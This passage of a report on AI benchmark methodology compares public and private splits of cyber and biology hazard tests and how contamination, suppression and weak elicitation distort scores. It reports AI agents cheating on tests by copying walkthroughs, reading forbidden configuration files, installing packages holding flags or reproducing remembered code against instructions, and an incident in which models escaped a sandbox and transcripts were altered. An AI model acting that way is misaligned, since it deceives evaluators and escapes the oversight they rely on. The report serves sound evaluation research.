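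*AILuminate* (2025), a test from the industry group MLCommons, has a suitable design, although it measures whether chatbots give harmful answers and not what they are able to do. It has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones, drawn at random from a single pool. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice prompts, supplies the rest on request and keeps the official ones secret. It also holds prompts in reserve to check for overfitting. MLCommons' *Technical Users* says developers may use practice material while they train a model to behave safely, and should expect broadly similar results on the official test. A model that had learned to refuse only the practice prompts would give more harmful answers on the official ones. MLCommons has the data to check this, but does not appear to have published the comparison.

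Researchers could test for suppression directly by writing a new pool of WMDP-style questions, splitting it at random, tuning an unlearning method against one half, and scoring the model on both halves before and after. Suppose the model starts at 60% on each half and ends at 30% on the half used for tuning (the public score) and 50% on the other (the private score). If further training on unrelated text brought both scores back to 60%, all the lost points were suppressed ability. The gap of −20 points between the public and private scores would then have the right sign, but the public score would be 30 points too low and the private score 10 points too low.

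## Other evidence needed to establish the sign of the error

A tester who has measured a gap still needs three other numbers to get the error of the public score:

error = gap − d + l + c.

Testers can get d, the difficulty difference, from placebo gaps. They need other evidence to determine leakage (l) and shared error (c), and to find out whether exposure had any effect. They can read transcripts, compare older tasks with newer ones, deliberately expose a copy of the model, search for traces of memorised text, and repeat the test with more effort.

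### Reading transcripts

When an AI agent attempts a hacking task, the test software records every command and reply. CAISI used an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past tests, and people checked each case of successful cheating that CAISI reports. On Cybench, agents had looked up walkthroughs that contestants or organisers posted after the original competitions. GPT-5 succeeded this way in three cases and o3 in one. In one of its three cases, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for the letters that mark a flag, and submitted the match. CAISI did not find the other models, which included Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1, succeeding this way.

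An agent can find an answer during the test without having seen it in training, so even a model older than the task may find the answer online. It doesn't need the internet if the answer is somewhere in the test environment. Some agents came across a Cybench flag in a configuration file that they were not meant to read.

Copying from a walkthrough adds to the memorisation effect, m, because walkthroughs mostly exist for public tasks. A carelessly written configuration file can reveal a private flag as easily as a public one. If the same people build both splits and make the same mistake in each, they create a positive shared error but no gap between public and private scores. Faulty scoring can do the same. In CVE-Bench, the model must attack a server through one specified flaw, but the scoring program checks only for the effect, such as a server that stops responding. CAISI's version combines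 some of the public tasks with private ones. GPT-4o passed one task without using the specified flaw by sending the server random data until it was overwhelmed, a method that doesn't depend on the task being public.

Testers can mark these runs as failures and recalculate both scores. The corrected scores may be slightly too low, since a model that copied an answer might have solved the task anyway. It is better to remove the shortcut and run the task again. Banning the internet entirely would also block legitimate uses, such as installing software and reading documentation. CAISI now lets agents on cyber tasks install packages and visit a short list of approved sites. It also found that some of its old instructions had been too strict. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden models to look up any additional information, which kept them from downloading the target's source code, a step a human researcher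 would often take. Such a rule can lower both public and private scores.

Transcript review has limits. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed cases, and a transcript can't show whether a model worked out a correct command or remembered it. In extreme cases, the transcript itself may be unreliable. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cyber test, with some safety settings deliberately relaxed, escaped their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) and broke into outside systems. Investigators later found altered transcripts. Angulo and colleagues therefore want testers to monitor the sandbox's boundary separately.

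### Comparing older and newer tasks

Testers can also compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. As with OpenAI's two sets of browser flaws, better results on the older tasks could come from memory or from the newer tasks being harder.

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared tasks this way for nine models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7. The researchers built 12 vulnerable websites, wrote 346 tasks covering the stages of an attack, and sorted the tasks by whether the flaws involved had become public before each model's knowledge cutoff. In the first stage, where the model looks for possible weaknesses in the site, all nine models matched experts' lists more closely on the older flaws, by 0.10 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models had to write working attack code, all nine did worse on the older flaws, by 29 to 75 percentage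 points. GPT-4o's attacks worked 6% of the time on the older flaws and 55% of the time on the newer ones.

Yang and colleagues conclude that exposure had little effect, because the older flaws gave no consistent advantage across the stages. But neither of these two stages' differences is a usable estimate of m. Within each stage, the difference had the same sign for every model, which suggests that the two groups contain different kinds of task. The "newer" group also includes undisclosed flaws and general weaknesses, such as poor passwords, that have no entry in public databases. Such flaws and weaknesses are harder to look up and may be easier to exploit. The first stage also used a live search engine, which would favour well-documented flaws even if the model had memorised nothing about them.

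Comparing two models on the same flaws would work better. In PentestEval, 83 flaws became public between GPT-3.5 Turbo's cutoff in September 2021 and GPT-4o's in October 2023. If GPT-4o's lead is larger on those 83 than on equally difficult flaws that both models could have seen, exposure becomes a more likely explanation for the extra lead.

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered AI agents in five hacking competitions in 2025 while the contests were still running and no solutions had been published. All the agents shared one team account, and a program submitted only the first correct flag for each task, so the agents hardly affected the human rankings. With up to three attempts per task, the agents solved 6.3% of the live tasks on average. They solved 14.4% of the tasks in NYU CTF Bench, a public collection from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. All six combinations of model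 and agent software did better on the old tasks.

The live tasks may simply have been harder. CTFtime, a website that tracks these competitions, gives each event a weight, and the weights suggest broadly similar difficulty. But Lee and colleagues consider this measure coarse and say they can't separate difficulty from contamination. Comparing the three models doesn't separate them either. In log-odds, their gaps are 0.98 for GPT-4.1, 0.97 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.87 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Harder live tasks would produce similar gaps across models, but so would similar contamination, which is plausible because all three models' training data run past 2023.

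Lee and colleagues also told agents not to use prior knowledge of the old tasks. The success rate of two models fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, which they attribute largely to contamination. But the instruction forbade "any pre-trained knowledge", which may also have discouraged the agents from using ordinary security knowledge, and a drop of 14 solved tasks out of 360 could be partly due to chance.

The live scores may become more useful once the solutions are online and newer models have had a chance to learn them. The scores can then serve as a baseline, because they measure how hard the tasks were for models that could not have seen them.

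### Exposing a copy on purpose

To find out how large a gap memorisation could produce, a developer can train one copy of a model on the public split and a second copy on the same amount of unrelated text, then test both copies on both splits. Suppose the second copy scores 60% on the public questions and 55% on the private ones, while the first scores 72% and 58%. Training on the public split raised the public score by 12 points and the private score by 3, so the gap grew by only 9 points, from 5 to 14.

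The second copy is needed because further training can change scores by itself. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) reports that a model trained on answers alone showed an apparent trace of them, which was drift that clean training also caused.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026), one of the larger recent experiments of this kind, used 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task has four possible answers and no clues to the right one, so a model that hasn't seen the answer can only guess. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two add-ons, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, with every record repeated 32 times. Every task therefore had one score from a copy of the model that had seen its answer and one from a copy that hadn't. Seeing the answers raised accuracy from about 25% to between 28% and 36%, a gain of 3.2 to 10.7 points.

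Rewording the tasks barely reduced the gains. The largest gain fell from 10.7 points to 10.3, so a tester who used the reworded tasks as a private split would have seen a gap of less than half a point. The exact sizes don't transfer to hazard tests, because even a highly skilled model couldn't solve Singh's tasks without the leaked fact, and Singh ran the add-ons at reduced strength, with scaling factors of 0.28 to 0.44.

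Other experiments show how much the number of copies matters. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on data containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With 10 copies or fewer, scores stayed near the baseline, but at about 100 copies they rose sharply to the ceiling. In these models, rewording the problems eliminated the gain. The result probably differs from Singh's because Singh's models had to recall one short fact, while these had to reproduce whole solutions, some nearly 2,000 tokens long. A multiple-choice answer or a flag is closer to Singh's case, and a long written protocol is closer to MATH. Model size may also matter, since the largest of Schaeffer and colleagues' models had only 344 million parameters.

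The timing of the exposure matters too. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) added three copies of six tests to the fine-tuning data of a finished model, and its average score was 10.8 points higher than that of a copy fine-tuned on clean data. The effect of text seen early in training may fade. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted test questions and other text up to 256 times into the training data of models with up to 8 billion parameters. They found that models can forget text that isn't repeated later in training, and that the same number of copies has less effect in a larger body of data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated questions up to 144 times and suggests that the effect of heavy exposure might not fade entirely.

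Similar exposure can also affect models differently. After correcting for difficulty, Xiao and Cheng found that training on the test itself widened the gap between scores on original and paraphrased questions by 18.7 points on average, but the standard deviation across models was 14.6 points.

A developer should train with different numbers of copies of the public split, added early and late in training, and treat the results as a range. If even 100 copies widen the gap between public and private scores by only 4 points, memorisation is unlikely to account for an unexplained gap of 15. If 10 copies widen it by 15, memorisation could be the cause, but the experiment doesn't show that the real model's training data contained the questions.

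### Detecting memorised text

Contamination detectors are meant to tell whether a model was trained on a particular text. Many use the probability that the model gives each word, which tends to be higher for text it has memorised. Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as AUC, the chance that it ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it, so random guessing scores 50%.

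Most detectors do little better than chance when a text appeared only once in the training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) found that three detectors performed close to chance on such text but improved as the number of copies rose. Reading the model's internal activations hasn't solved the problem. Braun cites one such detector that scored 54.0% on test questions seen once and 51.9% on questions seen twice. Braun's own method found nothing in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Higher published figures should be treated with caution because seen and unseen texts often differ in topic or date. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) notes that changing the unseen comparison texts changed the results of an earlier study.

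Pooling many questions makes a weak signal easier to find. Shihab and colleagues estimate that an auditor needs roughly

n = (2.49 / (a × e))²

questions for 80% power. Here a is the share of questions that the model has seen, and e is the difference between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an AUC of 54% corresponds to an e of about 0.14. The auditor would need about 310 questions if the model had seen all of them, and about 1,230 if it had seen half. Many hazard tests are smaller than that. The formula is also only a rough guide, because Shihab and colleagues found it unreliable when it called for few questions.

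A report of "no evidence of contamination" means little unless the auditor also states how much contamination the method could have detected. Shihab and colleagues cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audits were correct.

Even a reliable detector of whether a model has seen the published questions would not establish the sign of the error. The model may have learned the answers, learned to refuse the questions, or been unaffected by seeing them.

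### How private questions leak

Withholding the questions stops only one of the five kinds of contamination that Angulo and colleagues describe, and the other four each need their own precaution. Owners can control the documents they write questions from, or combine several documents in one question. They can base forecasting questions on events still unresolved at the model's cutoff. Changing names and numbers while keeping the required skill the same shows whether a model relies on familiar patterns. Testers need to isolate every run and review its transcript to catch answers found during the test. None of the 38 documents that Angulo and colleagues assessed addressed all five kinds.

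Withheld questions can still leak through the company that hosts the model, which receives them in every test. A company whose AI judge marks the answers may receive the questions too. If an agent can search the web, its queries may pass parts of the question to a search engine. Any of these companies could keep logs and later train on them, perhaps by accident. The logs won't usually include the official answers, but they do include the model's attempts, and a successful attempt at a hacking task is a complete worked solution.

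Repeated testing can distort private scores even if nobody keeps the questions. Suppose a developer tests ten equally capable versions of a model on 100 private questions, and each version has an expected score of 60%. If the versions' results have a correlation of 0.5, the top score will be about 5 points too high on average through luck alone. The developer would probably release the top scorer if this were a maths test, but on a hazard test it might prefer the lowest scorer, whose private score would be about 5 points too low. The term l would then be negative, even though no questions had leaked. Test owners can limit this distortion by restricting the number of tests or withholding exact scores.

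To measure leakage, an owner can hold back a random part of the private pool and share it with no one. If a model scores 65% on the used private questions and 60% on the reserve, leakage or selection has raised its score by about 5 points, apart from chance. The reserve questions are no longer fresh once the owner has run them on an outside server. The comparison also misses carry-over from the public questions, because that would raise the reserve score too. Measuring carry-over requires the exposed-copy experiment.

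### Stronger elicitation on both splits

The direct test for weak elicitation is to give the model better tools, better prompts and more attempts, remove its refusals, and run both splits again. None of the checks above is a good way to find it.

PentestEval shows how much the software around a model can affect its success on tasks that weren't public beforehand. Yang and colleagues ran four automated attack systems, all using GPT-4o, three times on each of the 12 websites. Two systems each succeeded in 31% of their runs, one in 6% and one in 3%. A test using only the last system would have understated the model's success rate with better software by 28 percentage points.

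Prompts had smaller and less predictable effects. On the stage where a model chooses which weakness to attack next, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average score from 0.25 to 0.31. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0.32 to 0.55, but Qwen-Max fell from 0.34 to 0.27. Testers therefore need to adapt the set-up to each model, using a third set of questions because a set-up tuned on the public split could overfit to it and widen the gap.

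Better tools can also expose an agent to published solutions. When Lee and colleagues gave one agent web search, its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. Its logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 of which involved copying a flag. Once, the agent installed a software package that contained the flags for the whole collection. Some of the rise may reflect legitimate research, which human contestants also do. A similar rise on private tasks with no solutions online would be much better evidence that the original set-up had held the model back.

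In the earlier invented example with scores of 48 and 40, a full-effort rerun would give 68 and 60. The gap would still be 8, but the new private score would equal T and reveal that the original 48 was too low. In general,

T = full-effort private score + d − l.

A tester can compare the original public score with this estimate of T without knowing m or s separately. If the estimate is clearly higher, the public score understated what the model can do. A lower estimate is less conclusive, because the public score may have been too high, or the rerun may still have fallen short of full effort and another team might get more out of the model.

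The table lists the most useful check for each unknown.

| Unknown | Check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unexposed full-effort score (T) | Full-effort run on the private split, corrected for d and l | More effort might raise it further |
| Memorisation effect (m) | Exposed copy compared with a clean copy; transcripts for answers found during the test | The real amount of exposure is usually unknown |
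| Suppression effect (s) | A copy trained to refuse or forget the public split, compared with a clean copy; a rerun of the real model without refusals | Shows what suppression could do, and the rerun also removes refusals unrelated to publication |
| Shared error (c) | Stronger elicitation on both splits; transcripts for shortcuts and scoring faults | Finds only the faults that testers manage to fix |
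| Difficulty difference (d) | Random assignment; placebo gap from clean models | Chance, and clean models that differ in ability from the one under test |
| Leakage (l) | Used private questions compared with an unused reserve; exposed copy for carry-over | The reserve stays fresh only until its first use on an outside server |

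## Public and private results in cyber tests

Published cyber results leave out most of the numbers needed to interpret a gap between public and private scores. Government testers appear to have compared the two on hacking tasks only twice, both in 2024, and neither account gives the size of the gap. CAISI's 2026 assessments also compare public and private scores, but the private test CAISI built for them measures ordinary software engineering rather than hacking.

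### British comparisons in 2024

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on their tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, done before Anthropic released it. UK AISI used 15 public hacking tasks from the CSAW competition, along with private tasks it wrote to capture particular kinds of misuse. In one private task, the model has to corrupt a network's stored address records so that victims' computers connect to a machine the attacker has chosen.

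The model did slightly worse on the private tasks. AISI wrote that this could be consistent with contamination, but that the comparison was highly uncertain because the tasks were few, the two sets contained different kinds, and nobody had graded their difficulty blind. It still took the result as some evidence that contamination did not explain its qualitative conclusions. AISI covered the comparison in three sentences and two charts, and did not state either score in the text.

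The lack of blind grading could have affected the results. Whoever wrote or adapted a task proposed its difficulty level, and an AISI researcher adjusted the levels for consistency. For the CSAW tasks, the graders also knew how human competitors had done. AISI then cut some of the public tasks' instructions to match the terse private ones, so the model may have had less help than the human competitors. If that made the public tasks harder than their assigned levels, it would have hidden part of any memorisation effect.

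AISI can rule out wholesale memorisation. If most of the model's successes had come from remembered solutions, it would have failed most of the private tasks, and even a comparison this noisy would probably have shown that. But with a margin of about ±30 points, a slightly lower private score is also compatible with memorisation having raised the public score by 10 or 15 points.

The published totals allow a stricter check that counts only private tasks. Given ten attempts at each task, the model solved 26 (90%) of the 29 tasks that AISI rated at the level of a technical non-expert, such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security. At most 15 of the 29 were public, so at least 14 were private. Even if all three tasks it failed were private, the model solved at least 11 of 14, or 79%. It could therefore do most tasks at this level even when the public ones are excluded.

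The check gives no such assurance at the next level up. The model solved five of the 14 tasks that AISI rated at apprentice level (one to three years of professional experience), and all five could have been public tasks.

In AISI's tests of attack planning and execution, the model failed all eight tasks at apprentice level or above. Weak elicitation could have caused these failures, though memorisation could not. AISI had already raised the scores by fixing a faulty Python tool and a mishandled setting, and it tried only one agent design. Any remaining faults of this kind would be shared errors that lowered both public and private scores, so comparing the two could not have revealed them. The comparison supports the claim that the model had some hacking skill, but not the more reassuring claim that the skill stopped at a certain level.

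US AISI and UK AISI do not repeat the comparison in their December 2024 report on o1, which breaks down the British results only by skill and difficulty. The figures do show how unstable scores on small groups of tasks are. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% on 14 apprentice-level tasks in November and 46% on 13 in the o1 report, a change that one more success and one fewer task would fully explain.

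AISI had made a rougher comparison in May 2024, in its first technical post on model testing (AISI, 2024). It gave five models 95 public tasks, 83 from a contest for high-school students and 12 from CSAW, which is aimed at university students, along with 10 private tasks written by experts. The models performed "comparably" on the private tasks, and AISI inferred that leaked solutions were unlikely to explain the results.

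It is unclear which public scores the private scores were comparable to. The best models solved more than half of the high-school tasks, but on the university tasks they made progress only in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Scores on ten private tasks of medium difficulty could have matched the public average whether or not the models remembered solutions to the public tasks. The comparison is also imprecise because there were so few private tasks. At a 50% success rate, the difference between scores on 95 public and 10 private tasks has a 95% interval of about ±33 percentage points.

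### PortBench and SWE-bench Verified

The Chinese company DeepSeek published results that put its open-weight model V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro itself and found it closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Seven of the nine tests CAISI used were public. The other two were ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles and PortBench, which CAISI built and has not released.

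In PortBench, a model translates a command-line program from one programming language to another, and hidden test cases check the result. The test measures software engineering ability, so a high score is not in itself evidence of danger. The closest public test in CAISI's set is SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix reported bugs in open-source projects such as Django.

CAISI measured hacking skill with CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks from a platform developed by Arizona State University. In its July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI describes CTF-Archive as public. For that assessment, it added ExploitBench, which is also public. As a result, neither assessment includes a private score for hacking skill.

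The table combines the two assessments, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Gap | CTF-Archive (public, cyber) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 | 71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% | 10 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% | 26 | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 | 32% |
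| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% | 34 | 39% |

The common inference would imply that overfitting added 30 points to V4 Pro's SWE-bench score, 34 to GLM-5.2's, and 32 to that of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. It would also imply that Anthropic's models became more contaminated between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 scored 8 points higher on SWE-bench but only about 1 point higher on PortBench. That difference could reflect overfitting or a real improvement at repairing existing code.

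Gaps this large can arise without overfitting. Suppose that 70% of the public tasks are easy and 30% are very hard, while all the private tasks are of medium difficulty. A weaker model solves 98% of the easy tasks, 18% of the hard ones and 44% of the medium ones, so it scores 74% on the public test and 44% on the private one. A stronger model solves 100% of the easy tasks, 37% of the hard ones and 78% of the medium ones, so it scores 81% and 78%. Neither model has seen any of the tasks, but their scores match those of V4 Pro and GPT-5.5.

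Overfitting could explain V4 Pro's scores equally well, so the two scores alone don't favour either explanation. If the tests were equally hard, the model's real success rate on both were 44%, and remembered solutions added 30 points to its public score, it would also score 74% on the public test and 44% on the private one.

Comparing models of similar strength is more informative. GPT-5.4 mini scores close to V4 Pro on both tests, and its gap is 2 points larger than V4 Pro's and about 2 points smaller than GLM-5.2's. The two Chinese models' gaps have standard errors of about 5 or 6 points, so chance could easily explain these differences. The scores therefore provide no evidence that either Chinese model overfitted to SWE-bench more than GPT-5.4 mini did. All three may have overfitted by a similar amount, because nobody has shown that GPT-5.4 mini did not overfit.

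The two tests also differ in ways that keep their errors from cancelling out. CAISI allowed twice as many tokens per task on PortBench as on SWE-bench. It says its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets. If its set-up lowered SWE-bench scores more than PortBench scores, the measured gaps are too small.

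DeepSeek's choice of tests could explain part of its disagreement with CAISI. A company can make its model look better by reporting only the tests on which it did well, even if the model had never seen any of the questions before. DeepSeek's report left out CTF-Archive, a public test on which V4 Pro did much worse than GPT-5.5, scoring 32% by CAISI's estimate from a subset of the tasks. A public test can therefore show the same lag as a private one.

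### Whether outsiders can trust a private score

CAISI took several steps to make its results credible. It committed to its overall set of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. For both Chinese models, it reproduced the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, to rule out mistakes in the set-up. For GLM-5.2, it also reproduced a maths result. It ran both models on its own servers, so it could test them without sending the private tasks to either company.

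These checks cover only some of the possible errors. Reproducing a score on short questions doesn't show that an agent had the right tools for a long programming job. Small choices mattered even in maths, where scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. CAISI tested the American models through cloud services, which received the PortBench tasks, so leakage could have narrowed the gaps of later American models. There's no evidence that the tasks leaked, but because they could have, GPT-5.5's 3-point gap doesn't prove that the model is uncontaminated.

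Critics of private tests object that outsiders cannot find such errors. The conflicts of interest that Truong and colleagues worry about could arise with PortBench, because CAISI is an American agency comparing Chinese models with American ones. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai make the more practical complaint that limited access to open, reproducible networks of simulated machines holds back systematic testing of AI hacking skills.

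Truong and colleagues describe a private test that outsiders can partly check, the face recognition test run by NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. NIST keeps the test images secret but publishes its protocols and detailed results. PortBench is not yet that open. In May 2026 CAISI promised an in-depth description of PortBench, but its July assessment still describes the test in two sentences. Neither assessment gives the number of tasks. GLM-5.2's standard error of 4.5 points implies at most about 120 tasks, if CAISI calculated the error in the usual way.

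CAISI could answer much of the criticism by releasing a random sample of the PortBench tasks, along with each model's scores on the released and unreleased parts. Outsiders could then judge the tasks' quality. Scores from before the release would also provide a placebo gap, which is the difference between the two parts when neither was public.

### Current private cyber suites

AISI and Irregular run the best-documented private cyber tests. Neither publishes a public score that can be subtracted from its private scores.

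| Suite | What it contains | Closest public comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AISI narrow tasks | 96 tasks at four levels, from technical non-expert to expert | The CSAW comparison of 2024 |
| AISI cyber ranges | Long attacks on simulated networks | None |
| Irregular Atomic Tasks | Self-contained tests of single skills, such as breaking a custom cipher | Trend on Cybench |
| Irregular CyScenarioBench | Attacks with many dependent stages | None |
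| Irregular FrontierCyber | Real phones, databases and other software | None |

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes how the company builds its scenarios. Its staff study a real incident, map the attacker's decisions and constraints as a branching tree, and then build a new network where a similar attack is possible. Some scenarios include simulated employees the model can try to deceive, or a meeting recording from which it must extract a password. Irregular publishes this method but keeps the scenarios secret, which is close to what Truong and colleagues recommend.

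Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tests models on real systems with their normal defences and no planted flaws. Every model starts from the same position and must reach the same goal, such as reading a phone's contacts, but it has to find its own way in. Because nobody knows the route beforehand, Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty and revises the estimate after seeing what the models achieved. A challenge also becomes easier when someone publishes a flaw or a new technique, so Irregular compares models only if they attempted the same dated version of the suite at the same time. Any future comparison with a public test would have to follow the same rule.

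The suite also includes some old software versions with known flaws. Irregular treats scores on these and scores on current software as measures of different skills, since exploiting a known flaw is different from discovering one. Comparing the two scores is therefore not a reliable test for exposure.

Irregular usually reports private scores on their own. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* gives GPT-5.3-Codex Atomic Tasks scores of 86% on network security, 72% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% on evading detection. The model completed no CyScenarioBench scenario, and Irregular judged it broadly similar to GPT-5.2. Irregular's later *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 also completed none, but that GPT-5.2 had shown stronger end-to-end performance on the same suite. The two accounts may be compatible, because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex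 in OpenAI's agent software and GPT-5.2 in its own, and the scenarios may have changed in between. Outsiders can't find out which explanation is right.

### Trends and rankings

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* compares public and private trends. The best scores on Cybench, a public benchmark, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Success rates on the hardest of the private Atomic Tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025, then reached about 60% by late autumn. Memorised Cybench solutions can't easily explain the private rise, so at least some of the public improvement was probably real.

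The Cybench figure is for a leading model on tasks of mixed difficulty, while the private figure is an average over several leading models on hard tasks, so the 22-point difference between 82% and 60% is not a gap in the sense used here. Irregular also changed its agent software over the period and attributes part of the rise in private scores to better software and tools.

Public and private cyber tests can also be compared by how they rank models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar hacking skills on its public tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the same result on 70 of its narrow tasks. But GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated networks. Irregular placed GLM-5.2 in a similar range to Opus 4.6 overall, but found it less reliable and weaker in long attacks.

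This agreement makes it less likely that exposure to public tests gave GLM-5.2 a large advantage over Opus 4.6. It is weak evidence about whether the scores are too high or too low, because the models would still look equal if poor tools had lowered all their scores by the same amount.

Small token budgets cause this kind of shared error in practice. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular reran some of their private tasks with much larger limits. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 used a limit of 2.5 million tokens. When AISI repeated it with 50 million tokens and all 96 tasks, GLM-5.2 still matched the same models. A ranking can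 therefore stay the same even when every score in it is well below what the models can do.

Subtracting scores is even less useful when the tests use different units. In their assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI / CAISI paired the public ExploitBench with The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and reached step 17 on average, or 53% of the way through the attack. GLM-5.2 scored 24% and reached step 11, or 34%. These percentages have no common scale, because ExploitBench awards credit for increasingly powerful attacks on a browser component, while The Last Ones counts steps through a network that its builders deliberately left vulnerable. The resulting gaps of −21 and −10 points are therefore not evidence that publication lowered the ExploitBench scores.

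The ranking is still informative. Both tests put Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and well below the leading American models. The American models ran their own code on the target in an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

### Errors in private cyber scores

Private cyber tasks are often built from public software, so a model may know much of the material even if it has never seen the task. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Even without internet access, a model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version, and the difference may reveal the flaw.

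The 80% does not measure how much the score was inflated, because in some runs the remembered code gave the model an early clue, while in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had explicitly prohibited it. Irregular has also seen models from closed developers use remembered code.

If remembered code helps a model equally on public and private tasks, comparing the two scores won't reveal the error. Testers could measure the effect by planting similar flaws in new software that no model has seen. If memory had been helping, the model's success rate would be lower on the new software, provided the new software was as complex as the old.

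SiliconANGLE reports that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests models on flaws in real software, but fell behind it on two other cyber benchmarks. On CyScenarioBench, GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 scenarios, although this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. It may have done better on CyberGym because the code was familiar, or because it is better at finding flaws than at carrying out long attacks, as Irregular had found with GLM-5.2.

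Mistakes in a private test can also make an attack easier than the test's builders intended. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, simulates a well-defended company network with no planted route for the attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. But a misconfigured router let the attacking model fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI disclosed the fault and noted that larger budgets, better agent software or human help could have improved the results. It has not published a run with the router fixed, so it is unclear how much the mistake helped.

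## Public and private results in biology and virology tests

LAB-Bench is the clearest example in biology of a single set of questions split into public and private parts. FutureHouse, a research organisation that aims to automate science, released it in July 2024. Its 2,457 multiple-choice questions cover ordinary research skills, such as reading figures, searching databases and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. FutureHouse announced that it was publishing 80% of the questions and keeping 20% private to check whether models were overfitting to the published ones (Rodriques, 2024).

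The announcement gives no private scores and doesn't explain how FutureHouse chose the private questions. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, a guide to running the public version, lists 1,967 questions, or 80.1% of the total. They include about the same share (33 of 41) of the Cloning Scenarios, which are long problems about assembling DNA. FutureHouse therefore seems to have withheld about a fifth of each category, which would keep the mix of subjects similar in both parts. It could have chosen those questions at random or by hand.

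The missing private scores may be recoverable. According to Inspect Evals, FutureHouse originally used the full set, which suggests that its first published scores cover both parts. If f is a model's score on all the questions and u is its score on the public 80%, then

private score = 5f − 4u, and gap = 5(u − f).

Someone could rerun a 2024 model on the public questions and calculate its score on the private ones. Because that model predates the questions' release, any difference between the two scores would be a placebo gap, one that training on the released questions could not have caused. But the calculation multiplies any discrepancy between the rerun and the original test by five, so a slightly better prompt that raised the rerun score by 2 points would create a false gap of 10 points. FutureHouse could avoid this problem by publishing its original scores for the public and private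 questions separately.

### LABBench2

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 1,912 tasks. The team released the dataset and the software to run it, and they mention no private part. They don't report how any model did on the private fifth of the original test. FutureHouse may have used those questions to look for contamination, but neither the 2024 announcement nor the 2026 paper gives a result.

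Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the kind of task. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to harder formats, since models now have to write most answers themselves and often have to find the right paper or file first. Their questions about figures and tables support this explanation. They asked each question in three ways, giving the model the image, the whole paper, or neither. Scores fell at each step even though all three versions came from the same new test, so the lower scores on LABBench2 are not clear evidence that models had memorised LAB-Bench.

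The original private questions are also becoming less useful. Models now match or beat people in several LAB-Bench categories, so memorisation can raise public scores only slightly above private ones. Even without that problem, with about 27 private protocol questions, the margin of error would be about ±21 points.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

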